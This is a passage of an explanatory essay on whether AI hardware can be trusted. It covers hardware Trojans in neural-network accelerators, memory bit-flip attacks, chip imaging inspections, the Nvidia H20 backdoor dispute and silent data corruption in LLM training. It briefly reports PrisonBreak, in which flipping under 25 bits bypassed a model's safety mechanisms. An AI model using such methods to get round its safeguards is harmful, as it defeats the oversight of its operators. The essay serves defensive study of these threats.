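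In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) attacked through the design tool FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA. Their altered version of FINN added a Trojan that counts images and interferes with either every fifth image or every image from the fifth onwards. FINN's verification missed the Trojan because it tries only one input and resets the circuit before each test, so the count never reaches five.

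| | Warnecke and colleagues | Amgain and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | unchanged | up to three units altered | unchanged |
| What sets off the Trojan | a patch in the image | a pattern in the image | the number of images processed |
| Added circuitry | 0.24% | about 0.1% or less | up to 7.5% |
| Effect | 78% of patched stop signs misread | every triggered image misread, in the simplest version | overall accuracy down by 0.9 to 83 percentage points |

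*Tiny Changes, Big Drops* presents six Trojans that gradually reduce a small network's accuracy, to as low as 15.2%, while adding about 0.3% more logic. A buyer who tested the chip only on delivery could miss them.

All these networks are small image classifiers. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 attack on accelerators for transformers, but no one seems to have published a test of a hardware Trojan on a full-sized language model. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers behind HAMLOCK, told Help Net Security that he expects the method to work on such models too and that his group is working on it.

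Research on memory faults suggests that such a Trojan might need to change very little. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single well-chosen bit can bring a large language model close to random guessing. *TFL* (2026) describes an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, in which flipping fewer than 25 bits bypassed a model's safety mechanisms. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flipping a bit chosen by studying a language model also at least halved the accuracy of image-reading models built on that model.

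An attacker can flip bits in memory without altering the circuit. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 by rapidly and repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. The flips reduced the accuracy of some models by up to 80%. *GPUThor* (2026) extends this kind of attack to GPUs with error-correcting memory. A hash taken when the weights were loaded would not detect such a change. A second hash of the weights in memory would detect it, but not a Trojan that swaps parameters inside the accelerator.

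### Which checks would notice

Suppose a car contains the traffic-sign Trojan, ready to activate. Hashing the model file or checking the developer's signature won't detect it, because the file is intact. The proof checker also accepts a robustness certificate, because the certificate covers the network in the file.

Attestation fails because it takes its measurements before the swap. In the hospital's protocol, software hashes the model in the computer's memory and the GPU hashes its own firmware, and both hashes are correct. Engineers could have the accelerator hash the parameters just before it uses them, but then the suspect chip would be computing the hash. A public log like Apple's doesn't help either, because it lists software and the Trojan is a circuit.

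In proof-carrying hardware, the consumer derives the claim from the delivered circuit, and a dishonest producer can't prove that an altered circuit matches an honest specification. Warnecke and colleagues are therefore too quick to dismiss the method on the grounds that the malicious supplier would write the proof, which is one of their objections. The practical obstacles are more serious. The buyer would need a specification of the accelerator, but Xilinx encrypts the DPU's source code, and Warnecke and colleagues doubt that the method scales to circuits of this size. The method also can't detect a change that the factory makes to a fixed circuit. FINN-Tro looks like a better target because the trained network could serve as the specification and the Trojan is in the bitstream.

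A zero-knowledge proof of the output would expose the swap. Suppose the network should multiply an input of 2 by a committed weight of 3, and the Trojan replaces the 3 with a 5. The chip gets 10 instead of 6, and the operator can't feasibly prove that 10 is the product of the input and the committed weight. If the operator computes the proof on a second machine without the Trojan, the proof will be for 6, which doesn't match the answer the user received. The same holds for a Trojan that changes the final scores. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a lighter scheme for checking language models, lists hardware glitches in a model's deeper layers among the faults it is meant to detect.

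A failed proof doesn't show whether the cause was a Trojan, a defect or a dishonest operator. A car also can't wait for a proof before it brakes.

Recomputing the answer on independent hardware is faster, but an inspector who rechecks a sample will notice the Trojan only if the sample includes an input that triggers it. If one image in a million contains the patch, an inspector who rechecks 1,000 random images has about a 0.1% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the inspector would need about three million images, or nearly four million allowing for the patched signs that the Trojan fails to affect. The patch would be even rarer if an attacker put it on one sign for one afternoon. FINN-Tro is much easier to catch because even its mildest version changed at least 0.9% of the answers, so rechecking 300 answers would reveal it about 93% of the time.

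The second machine must not contain the same Trojan, which rules out another chip from the same source. But even chips without Trojans can give different answers, because they may add numbers in a different order. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues exploited this by altering image classifiers so that a chosen picture got different labels on two unmodified GPUs. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for almost every pair of GPUs they tried. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that either chip has a Trojan. The DPU avoids most of this problem because it uses fixed-point numbers, so investigators can compare its answers with those of the same 8-bit model running in software. If the car had stored its camera images, they could run them through the software version after a crash and find that the model itself had read the sign correctly.

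### Looking for the circuit itself

Measuring a chip's power consumption can reveal extra circuitry, but FINN-Tro changed consumption by no more than 9 milliwatts in chips that used about 1.6 to 2.1 watts. Amgain and colleagues expect normal variation between chips to hide their Trojan too.

Machine learning can find Trojans in design files. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025) describes a method with a true-positive rate of 96.60% and a true-negative rate of 99.99% on a standard set of examples. Those are good results, but the buyer of a closed accelerator doesn't have the design file, and a Trojan added at the factory wouldn't be in it. Finding a Trojan added there requires imaging the finished chip.

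Bhunia recommends checking the silicon and also monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. Warnecke and colleagues caution that such monitoring could eliminate much of the speed that accelerators are bought for. They also suggest changing the order in which parameters enter the chip, which would disable the attack without revealing it, because the Trojan couldn't locate the parameters it is supposed to replace.

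### Who could do it

A designer is in the best position to tamper with the accelerator, because they know what each part of the circuit does and decide what goes into it. A firm that supplies a ready-made module for someone else's chip is almost as well placed. Either would leave traces in design records that coworkers might review, but Warnecke and colleagues note that one rogue participant is often enough to carry out the attack.

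An attack through a tool supplier could affect many customers at once. Ahmed and colleagues consider a rogue developer or an outsider who gains control of one compiler component. Such an attack seems quite plausible for FPGA projects that rely on third-party compilers, especially when the compiler's own tests are as limited as FINN's.

A foundry, the factory that makes the chips, would find this attack harder. It would have to fit the extra circuit into a finished layout without disrupting the chip's timing, and it would need someone to load the replacement parameters later. A foundry caught doing this would probably lose its customers, so it would need a strong motive, such as pressure from a government. Warnecke and colleagues consider the whole attack feasible for states and multinational corporations.

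The owner of a finished chip can't realistically add circuits to it, although the owner of an FPGA can load a different bitstream. A company that wanted to deceive inspectors would usually find it easier to change the software. But some AI companies, including Google, design the accelerators they use, and such a company could insert a Trojan and load it without an accomplice. There is no evidence that any company has done this. Still, the more strictly inspectors check model files and software, the more a dishonest company would gain by altering the chip instead.

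No one has publicly confirmed a Trojan in an AI chip. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents have not been widely observed, and point to reported backdoors in military FPGAs and in modules that control how a device starts. A successful Trojan would look like an occasional hardware fault, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for a more conspicuous attack. But it also fits the simpler explanation that attackers have had easier options.

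### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip the company sells in China. The United States had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator said American AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips have mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also said US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked for explanations and "relevant proof materials".

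Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia also wrote in its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

The regulator could have supported its accusation by identifying a circuit or demonstrating a shutdown signal, but it did neither in its statement. Nvidia had the harder task of showing that something was absent from a chip whose design is secret. Zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation wouldn't have helped, since a chip that reports its location can still do every calculation correctly. Even if Nvidia had published the full design, at great commercial cost, its Chinese customers would still have had to find out whether the chips they received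 matched it.

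## Comparing finished chips with their design files

A laboratory with the H20's design files could take one of the chips apart, photograph its circuits and look for differences from the files. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four real chips. Each came from a different manufacturing generation, identified by a number that gets smaller as the chip's features do: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm).

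Digital chips consist mostly of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks for small operations such as XOR. A foundry offers its customers a library of hundreds of cell types, and the design file lists the type and position of every cell on the chip. Filler cells, which do nothing, occupy the gaps. Someone at the foundry with access to the file could insert a Trojan by replacing filler with working cells, or by swapping one cell type for another.

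*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a test in which the researchers split into two teams. The red team couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so it altered the design files. It made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four made the chip appear to have an extra cell, and six made it appear to have the wrong type of cell. The blue team then had to find 40 differences among 3.4 million cells without knowing where to look.

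1. A milling machine removed material from the back of the chip, and a chemical called choline hydroxide etched away the remaining silicon. The cells are in the chip's lowest layer, so the team could reach them from behind without stripping off the wiring above.
2. A scanning electron microscope took several thousand images of that layer.
3. Software stitched the images together and lined them up with the design file. Small stitching errors had distorted the picture into a slight trapezoid, which the software had to correct.
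4. The software cut out a separate picture of each cell.
5. Where the file listed filler, the software looked for vias, the vertical metal connections in working cells, which show up as bright dots.
6. It compared every other cell with a reference cell of the same type from the same chip, and flagged it if the two looked different.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
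| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum expect better results from a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips. The false alarms matter much less than the misses, because a person can look through a few hundred suspicious pictures.

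### Cells that look alike

The 28 nm chip might have been the hardest because its images were worse or because its cells look more alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images to tell these explanations apart. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each cell type, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the noise. They then scored how well different types matched. In one pair with 16 vias between them, 12 lined up, which gives a similarity of 0.75.

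Both explanations were partly right. The 28 nm images were noisier, but the cells were also more alike. Among cells of equal width with different functions, the average similarity was 0.5 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the older generations. Five pairs in the 28 nm library had identical via patterns, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nm and none at 65 nm.

Most of the look-alikes are gates with opposite outputs. XNOR gives 1 whenever XOR gives 0, and an inverter reverses a signal that a buffer passes on unchanged. If someone replaced the XOR gate in Drzevitzky's half adder with an XNOR gate, every sum bit would be wrong, but the chip might still look right in a photograph. Dorschel and colleagues showed that a few such swaps could defeat a processor's security checks, though they never manufactured the designs they used.

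Dorschel and colleagues' new method found every swap in the original experiment, including the three that the blue team had missed. The old images therefore contained enough information to find them all, but the old software didn't use it. The new method cut false alarms about swapped cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm. But false alarms rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the new method mistook bright spots for vias. The researchers recommend using the old and new methods together.

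This perfect score is weak evidence that a skilled attacker would be caught, because the red team chose its swaps at random. An attacker could choose one of the identical pairs, which neither method can reliably tell apart. A sharper microscope would reduce the noise, but identical patterns would still look the same. Dorschel and colleagues predict that the problem will get worse in newer generations. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from one library per generation, and the 40 nm library had fewer similar pairs than either of the older ones.

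Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the cell types that make up the identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues laid out a 28 nm design without these nine types, its area increased by only 0.013% and its power consumption by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Only the designer can take this precaution, and only before manufacture, so it doesn't help the buyer of an existing chip.

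Chips still need inspection even when their layouts have been made harder to tamper with. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 chip designers tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Doping and analog Trojans

Other Trojans don't change the shape of any part of the chip. Transistors work because the foundry adds small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described Trojans made only by changing the doping of some transistors. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang writes in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) that such changes would be invisible to most forms of inspection, including electron microscopes and high-resolution X-rays.

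This is slightly too pessimistic. In 2014, Sugawara and colleagues made differences in doping visible with an electron microscope. But Dorschel and colleagues expect that producing such images at uniformly high quality across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) also describes detection as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, especially for large, modern designs. A doping Trojan is usually harder to insert, though, because the attacker has to interfere with the manufacturing process, whereas one person with access to the design file can swap a cell.

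The hidden capacitor that Tegmark and Omohundro describe is the main component of A2, an analog Trojan that Yang, Hicks and colleagues presented in 2016. The capacitor slowly loses its charge, so ordinary tests are very unlikely to charge it fast enough to trigger the Trojan. Unlike a doping Trojan, A2 adds parts to the chip that can be photographed. The parts are tiny, and finding them would require detailed images and a design file to compare the images with.

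### Sampling and random selection

Imaging a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so an inspector can only examine samples and draw conclusions about the rest. If 1% of the chips in a large batch are altered, the probability that 299 random chips are all unaltered is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, so 299 samples give a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If one chip in 10,000 is altered, 299 samples give only about a 3% chance, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000. Imaging even 299 chips like the 28 nm one would take one microscope nearly 15 months.

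The number of samples an inspector needs depends on the attack. Foundries print circuits using masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A Trojan in the masks is in every chip printed from them, so a single sample could reveal it. Sampling works worst against someone who makes a few altered chips and slips them into one customer's deliveries. If one chip in a delivery of 1,000 is altered, destroying 299 of them gives about a 30% chance of finding it.

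These figures assume that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If dust or noise hid the change in half of the altered chips, the chance of detecting a 1% rate of tampering with 299 samples would be 78% instead of 95%. If the attacker had used a pair of identical-looking cells, the inspector would miss the change however many samples they checked.

Arms-control experts have a procedure for equipment that one side supplies and the other has to trust, such as a radiation detector for checking warheads. The supplier delivers several supposedly identical units, and the other side chooses at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose the inspectors receive ten units, use one and take five others apart. If the supplier tampers with one unit, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 50% chance that they will take it apart. If the supplier tampers with two,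 the chance that the inspectors will use an altered unit without discovering the tampering falls to about 9%, and the chance of discovery rises to 78%.

Inspectors could do the same with AI chips by randomly dividing each delivery between the data centre and the laboratory. The supplier would have to hand over all the chips before the inspectors divided them, and nobody could be allowed to swap or alter the chosen ones afterwards. The seals and component photographs that Apple uses for its servers might help prevent this tampering.

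### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Huang designed IRIS so that users can inspect the actual chip they will use. Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, which ordinary camera sensors can still weakly detect. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera and shone a 1,070 nm lamp at the back of a chip. The light passed through the silicon, reflected off the lowest layer of metal and returned to the camera. The chip can stay on its circuit board during inspection and still works afterwards. The method requires a package that leaves the back of the chip exposed, as many now do.

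Each pixel in Huang's images covers between 1.1 and 1.9 micrometres. A typical logic gate in a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so IRIS can't show whether someone has swapped a cell, but it can show larger structures, such as blocks of memory. One image covers a strip of the chip 0.8 mm wide, according to *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024), a post on Huang's blog, bunnie studios. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* describes a machine Huang has since built that photographs whole chips in minutes. Most users would take their own pictures with cheaper equipment and compare them with reference images from such a machine.

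To detect smaller changes, Huang proposes combining IRIS with a self-test in which the chip computes a checksum that depends on what it has been doing. A Trojan would need extra circuitry to produce the right checksum, and that circuitry would have to grow as the test included more of the chip's state, until it was large enough to see in infrared. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nm. This estimate is only a calculation, and the Trojan's extra gates might be scattered across the chip instead of forming a visible cluster.

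In 2026, Huang began offering a chip designed for this kind of inspection. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* describes a 22 nm security chip, about 4 mm on a side, in a package that allows infrared inspection. Anyone can download the source code of every part that computes on data. The closed parts include the USB interface, the voltage regulators and the framework that carries data between components. Huang compares them to wires, because what goes in should come out unchanged, but concedes that this doesn't rule out a backdoor. By the announcement, Huang had handed out hundreds of samples, and a first production run of a few thousand was under way. The chip is probably the closest anyone has come to the "design for transparency" that Tegmark and Omohundro called for.

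On the Baochip, a fairly modern chip, a designer could hide a few kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence of commands, and use them to store malicious code where a startup check wouldn't look. Even a cheap IRIS setup would reveal the extra block, according to bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026). Sharper infrared images, taken with an expensive laser microscope, also show how many columns each block has. They don't show individual rows, so someone at the foundry might be able to add one. So a user can rule out kilobytes of hidden memory, but not the few dozen bytes needed to store a stolen cryptographic key.

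### X-rays and the size of an AI accelerator

X-ray ptychography can show much finer detail without removing any layers. A beam scans overlapping spots on the chip, a detector records how the X-rays scatter, and a computer reconstructs the structure. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture. In 2017, Holler and colleagues at the Swiss Light Source imaged parts of chips at a resolution of about 15 nm, and by 2024 researchers there had reached about 4 nm.

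These pictures cover very little of a chip. The 2017 samples were cylinders about 10 micrometres wide, cut from the chips. A later version of the technique scans flat pieces instead. In principle, X-rays could check every chip and leave it working, but the X-ray source is the size of a building and only a few exist. Huang also points out that someone could tamper with a chip on the way there or back.

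Nvidia's H100 measures about 814 mm², which is about 850 times the area that the blue team examined on the 28 nm chip and about 50 times the area of the Baochip. The H100's Blackwell successors join two pieces of silicon, each roughly the size of the H100.

At the blue team's speed, imaging one H100 would take a single microscope about three and a half years, or 42 microscopes about a month. It would actually take longer, because the H100's features are much smaller than those of the chips the blue team imaged. Smaller features need smaller pixels, and halving a pixel's width quadruples the number of pixels. That is too slow for checking hundreds of samples, but a government could plausibly check one or two, which might be enough to find a Trojan in the masks.

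Area is less of a problem for infrared, since a machine that photographs a small chip in minutes might need only a few hours for an H100. But even at the machine's sharpest setting, each pixel would cover about 125 transistors on average, so an inspector would see only the larger blocks. Some of the newest manufacturing processes also put metal wiring on the back of the chip, which would block the light. Covering an H100 with X-rays would take about ten million of the 2017 cylinders.

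### Who has to hand over the files

The company that designed the chip has the layout file, and for most AI accelerators it treats that file as a trade secret. The foundry also has a copy, along with the confidential library of cells, but it normally can't share a customer's design. Without help from either company, an outsider can only compare chips with each other, which would expose a single altered chip but not a Trojan present in every chip.

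The blue team's method needs only the type and position of each cell from the design file, because it learns what the cells look like from the chip itself. Puschner and colleagues could therefore publish reduced design files, which other researchers have since used. A company might agree to give a trusted laboratory a similar list of cell types and positions. The laboratory couldn't use the list to check the wiring in the upper layers, though, and a Trojan could consist entirely of rerouted wires.

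A match also proves only that the foundry followed the file. Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, writes that attackers tend to prefer the design stage because they don't need access to a foundry. A Trojan already in the file would appear in both the file and the photograph, so the software would not flag it. A formal proof would help here. If a certificate contained the hash of the layout file and proved that the layout had a safety property, a laboratory could check sample chips against the same file and sign the result. That result would be evidence that the chips have the property, within the limits of the sampling and the images.

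No such proof exists for the H20. Nvidia could give its layout to a laboratory that both it and the Chinese regulator trusted, and the laboratory could compare the layout with chips chosen at random from deliveries to China. But the regulator suspected Nvidia, not the foundry. If Nvidia had designed a kill switch into the H20, every chip would match the layout, and the laboratory would have to work out what each part of the design was for to find it.

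## Manufacturing defects that pass factory tests

A chip can match its layout file cell for cell and still calculate wrongly. For example, one wire may have slightly too much resistance, so a signal sometimes arrives after the clock tick that should have captured it. The chip then returns a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Manufacturers test their chips, but they can't try every combination of inputs, stored values and temperatures, so some faulty chips pass.

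Two papers from 2021, one from Google and one from Meta, drew attention to the problem. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues described Google's "mercurial cores", which occasionally got certain operations wrong. (A core is a unit of a processor that can run its own program.) Google found a few of them per several thousand machines. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* warned that such errors were more common in data centres than earlier observations suggested. One of Meta's machines occasionally calculated a file's size as zero, which made a database lose files. Tracing an error like this to the processor could take months.

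### One processor in 2,770

Neither company published an exact rate. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate for Alibaba's cloud of 3.61 faulty processors in every 10,000, or about one in 2,770. The study tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months.

| When the test took place | Faulty processors found per 10,000 |
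|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| On delivery to the data centre | 0.18 |
| After installing the system, before service | 2.306 |
| Regular tests in service | 0.348 |

Nearly a tenth of the faulty processors passed all three of Alibaba's own checks before entering service, and some then passed several rounds of regular tests. The rate of faulty processors ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across nine processor designs, and was no lower in newer designs.

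Wang and colleagues studied 27 of the faulty processors in detail. Some faults seemed to affect a single instruction. On two processors, for example, they suspected the instruction that calculates an arctangent. On another, seven test programs used a faulty instruction but only two gave wrong results. Programs that failed typically used the faulty instruction far more often than programs that passed.

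Heat also affected whether errors appeared. One processor failed one test only above 59 °C, and days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. On six of the 27 processors, errors became exponentially more frequent as the temperature rose. Another processor failed a test only after a different test had heated it.

The effect of age is less clear. The ten processors the paper lists individually were between six months and about three years old. A processor that fails after passing earlier tests may have worn out, or the earlier tests may have missed a fault it always had.

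Most errors in floating-point numbers were small. In double precision, 99.9% of them changed the result by less than 0.02%, which would hardly matter for an infusion pump's hourly rate. But about 40% of the errors in 32-bit whole numbers, which a pump would use to count doses, changed the result by more than 100%.

### Corruption while training large models

Training a large language model takes thousands of GPUs running for a long time. They process data in parallel, combine their results and adjust the weights, so one wrong number can spread to every copy of the model.

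According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s over 54 days, and hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes roughly 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption, or about one incident every eight days. Google estimated that silent corruption could affect the training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks.

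*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million monitored GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is similar to earlier measurements. Most of the incidents didn't trigger the training software's alarms.

Even a visible error can be hard to trace. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs that started from the same saved copy of a model. In six of them the loss, a measure of the model's errors, suddenly jumped, but not always at the same step. A software bug would normally appear at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected machines offline.

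Other faults can damage a model without an obvious change in its training loss. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, flipped bits during the training of two small language models. Among flips in the forward pass, when the model processes its input, the most lasting damage came from those affecting the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. These flips barely changed the loss at first, while flips elsewhere in that pass caused larger jumps in the loss that faded. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites evidence that a permanent GPU fault can distort a model's weights without any unusual change in the loss.

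Errors during training don't invalidate a certificate for the finished model, because the certificate covers the final weights, however they were produced. The corrupted model may still be worse, and may lack the property its developers hoped to prove. The certificate's guarantee may fail later, when a faulty chip runs the certified model.

### Whether the rate for processors applies to accelerators

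Alibaba's rate doesn't apply directly to AI accelerators, because they have different circuits and often run at full load for months. Based on the available figures, their rate appears similar or somewhat higher. ZenML, summarising an account by Meta, reports about one fault per thousand devices for modern accelerators.

The ByteDance measurements allow a rough comparison. If the same 10,000 GPUs had done all 35 million GPU-hours of work, which would take 146 days, the 13 faulty ones would be 1.3 per thousand. The rate would be lower if the jobs had used more GPUs for less time each.

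Ordinary processors and GPUs seem to differ more in when their faults appear. Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they entered service. Of the GPU faults that Zheng and colleagues studied, tests before service found only 25%, and about 40% appeared around a year after installation. The GPU vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the resistance of some circuits. The sample is only 23 GPUs from one company, but it suggests that passing tests before service is weaker evidence of a sound accelerator than of a sound ordinary processor.

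### What a defect does to a proof

A certificate for a chip's design assumes that every gate works, as the light switch's theorem does. A given chip may have a defect that the factory tests missed, so the guarantee holds for that chip only with some probability.

If a fraction *p* of chips is faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that *n* chips are all fault-free is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Alibaba's overall rate, this is 0.999639¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for 10,000 chips, or about 2.7%. On average, between three and four would be faulty.

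| Faulty chips per 10,000 | 1 chip | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.348 (found by Alibaba in service) | 99.997% | 96.6% | 70.6% | 3.1% |
| 3.61 (all found by Alibaba) | 99.96% | 69.7% | 2.7% | practically 0 |
| 10 (reported for accelerators) | 99.9% | 36.8% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

Clusters are already larger than this. According to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026), Meta's Prometheus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs and should eventually have about a million. Even at the lowest rate in the table, about 35 of those million chips would be faulty.

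A guarantee may depend on only a few of a service's chips. If eight chips produce a chatbot's answer, the chance that all eight are sound is 99.7% at Alibaba's overall rate. A guarantee about every answer from a large service is much weaker, because some answers will come from faulty chips. A faulty chip may also never violate the property in the certificate. If a pump's processor gets only arctangents wrong and its program never calculates one, the limit on the dose still holds.

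The formula has the same form as Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for an imperfect world model, with chips in place of steps. But they want a *sound* upper bound on the probability of failure, and a measured rate doesn't provide one because it includes only the faults that the tests found. Wang and colleagues know of some faults that their tests missed.

### Screening chips in service

Operators can keep testing chips after installing them. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares two methods at Meta. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of production, and Ripple runs tests alongside normal work. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*, tests during normal work would find 70% of the corruptions within 15 days. Finding the rest requires out-of-production tests, which each machine undergoes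 about every six months.

At Alibaba, a round of tests ran every three months and took 10.55 hours, about 0.5% of a processor's time. In one large group of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault. Wang and colleagues shortened a round to about an hour by focusing on the programs that had found faults before. They also reduced the workload when a processor got unusually hot.

Screening works less well for GPUs. Lei and colleagues write that Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds about 70% of faulty GPUs and takes more than eight hours to identify one. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests miss more than 60%. Both groups include ByteDance engineers, so the gap may come from different tests or different samples of GPUs. Many defects appear only with particular data. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a faulty machine that had caused only subtle symptoms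 in earlier training runs, because the numbers inside those models were smaller.

### Running the calculation twice

If two chips perform the same calculation and get different results, at least one is wrong. Comparing results this way works for every kind of operation, but it doubles the computation and requires the calculation to be deterministic.

ByteDance's system SDCHunter avoids permanently doubling the computation by duplicating work only when something looks wrong during training. It then splits the cluster into two halves that process the same data for a few steps. Hashes of the results at certain points show which part of the cluster disagrees, and adding these hashes slows training by about 3%. The system has dealt with 40 incidents. Because it starts only after someone or something notices an anomaly, it can miss a fault that leaves the loss looking normal.

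Repeating a calculation on the same chip is simpler but less reliable. Xia and colleagues do this for the queries and keys, and their full set of protections increases running time by 1.65 to 6.76%. They assume that a fault won't cause the same error twice. But all the incidents Lei and colleagues detected came from permanent defects, and Wang and colleagues found that a faulty processor running the same program often flips the same bits. Repetition still helps, because many permanent defects cause errors only occasionally. On one faulty GPU, only one of 50 identical training runs produced a wrong result.

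With three chips, a majority vote can also correct the error. A proof could then assume only that the voting circuit and at least two of the three chips work. At Alibaba's rate of one faulty chip in 2,770, about one group of three in 2.6 million would have two or more faulty chips. This estimate assumes that faults are independent, but chips from the same batch may share a weakness. Using three chips also triples the cost.

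### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Checksums take much less computation than repeating the whole calculation. In the earlier example, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. If C is correct, its columns must add up to the same numbers, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

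Suppose a faulty multiplier turns the 50 into 51. The second column of C then adds up to 73 instead of 72, so that column contains an error. Row sums show which row it is in. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by (11, 15) gives 41 and 93, which are the correct row sums of C. The faulty second row adds up to 94, so the error is in the second row and second column, and subtracting 1 from that entry corrects it.

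For two matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, a column check takes about 26 million multiplications and some additions, compared with 134 billion multiplications for the product. The main difficulty is rounding. Between 1,024 and 2,048, the bf16 format can represent only every eighth whole number, so storing a result in that range can change it by up to 4. In a column of 5,120 such results, the rounding errors typically add up to about 165. A checker that tolerates differences of a few hundred to avoid constant false alarms will miss a fault that changes one entry by 100. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* adds that the multiplication programs are often in a vendor's closed library, where operators can't insert a check.

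AEGIS, a system by Lei and colleagues, reduces the rounding problem by using the higher precision in which GPUs add up products. When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation when a GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit. It also compares calculations that training performs twice anyway. These checks slowed training by 0.86%, and other methods later found only one corruption it had missed. An integer model like Sable's would avoid the rounding problem.

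A checksum covers only the multiplication. If an earlier step passes on a wrong number, the chip multiplies that number correctly and the checksum still matches. This gap is serious because Zheng and colleagues found that the units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the ones that multiply matrices. Error-correcting codes in memory have a similar limit, since they preserve a result that was already wrong when the chip stored it.

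### Why these checks need not stop an attacker

Unlike a random fault, an attacker can adapt to the checks. In the example above, an attacker could change C to [[20, 21], [42, 51]], which makes every entry wrong but keeps all the row and column sums correct. A random fault is very unlikely to produce this pattern. Freivalds' test, which uses random multipliers, would probably catch the change.

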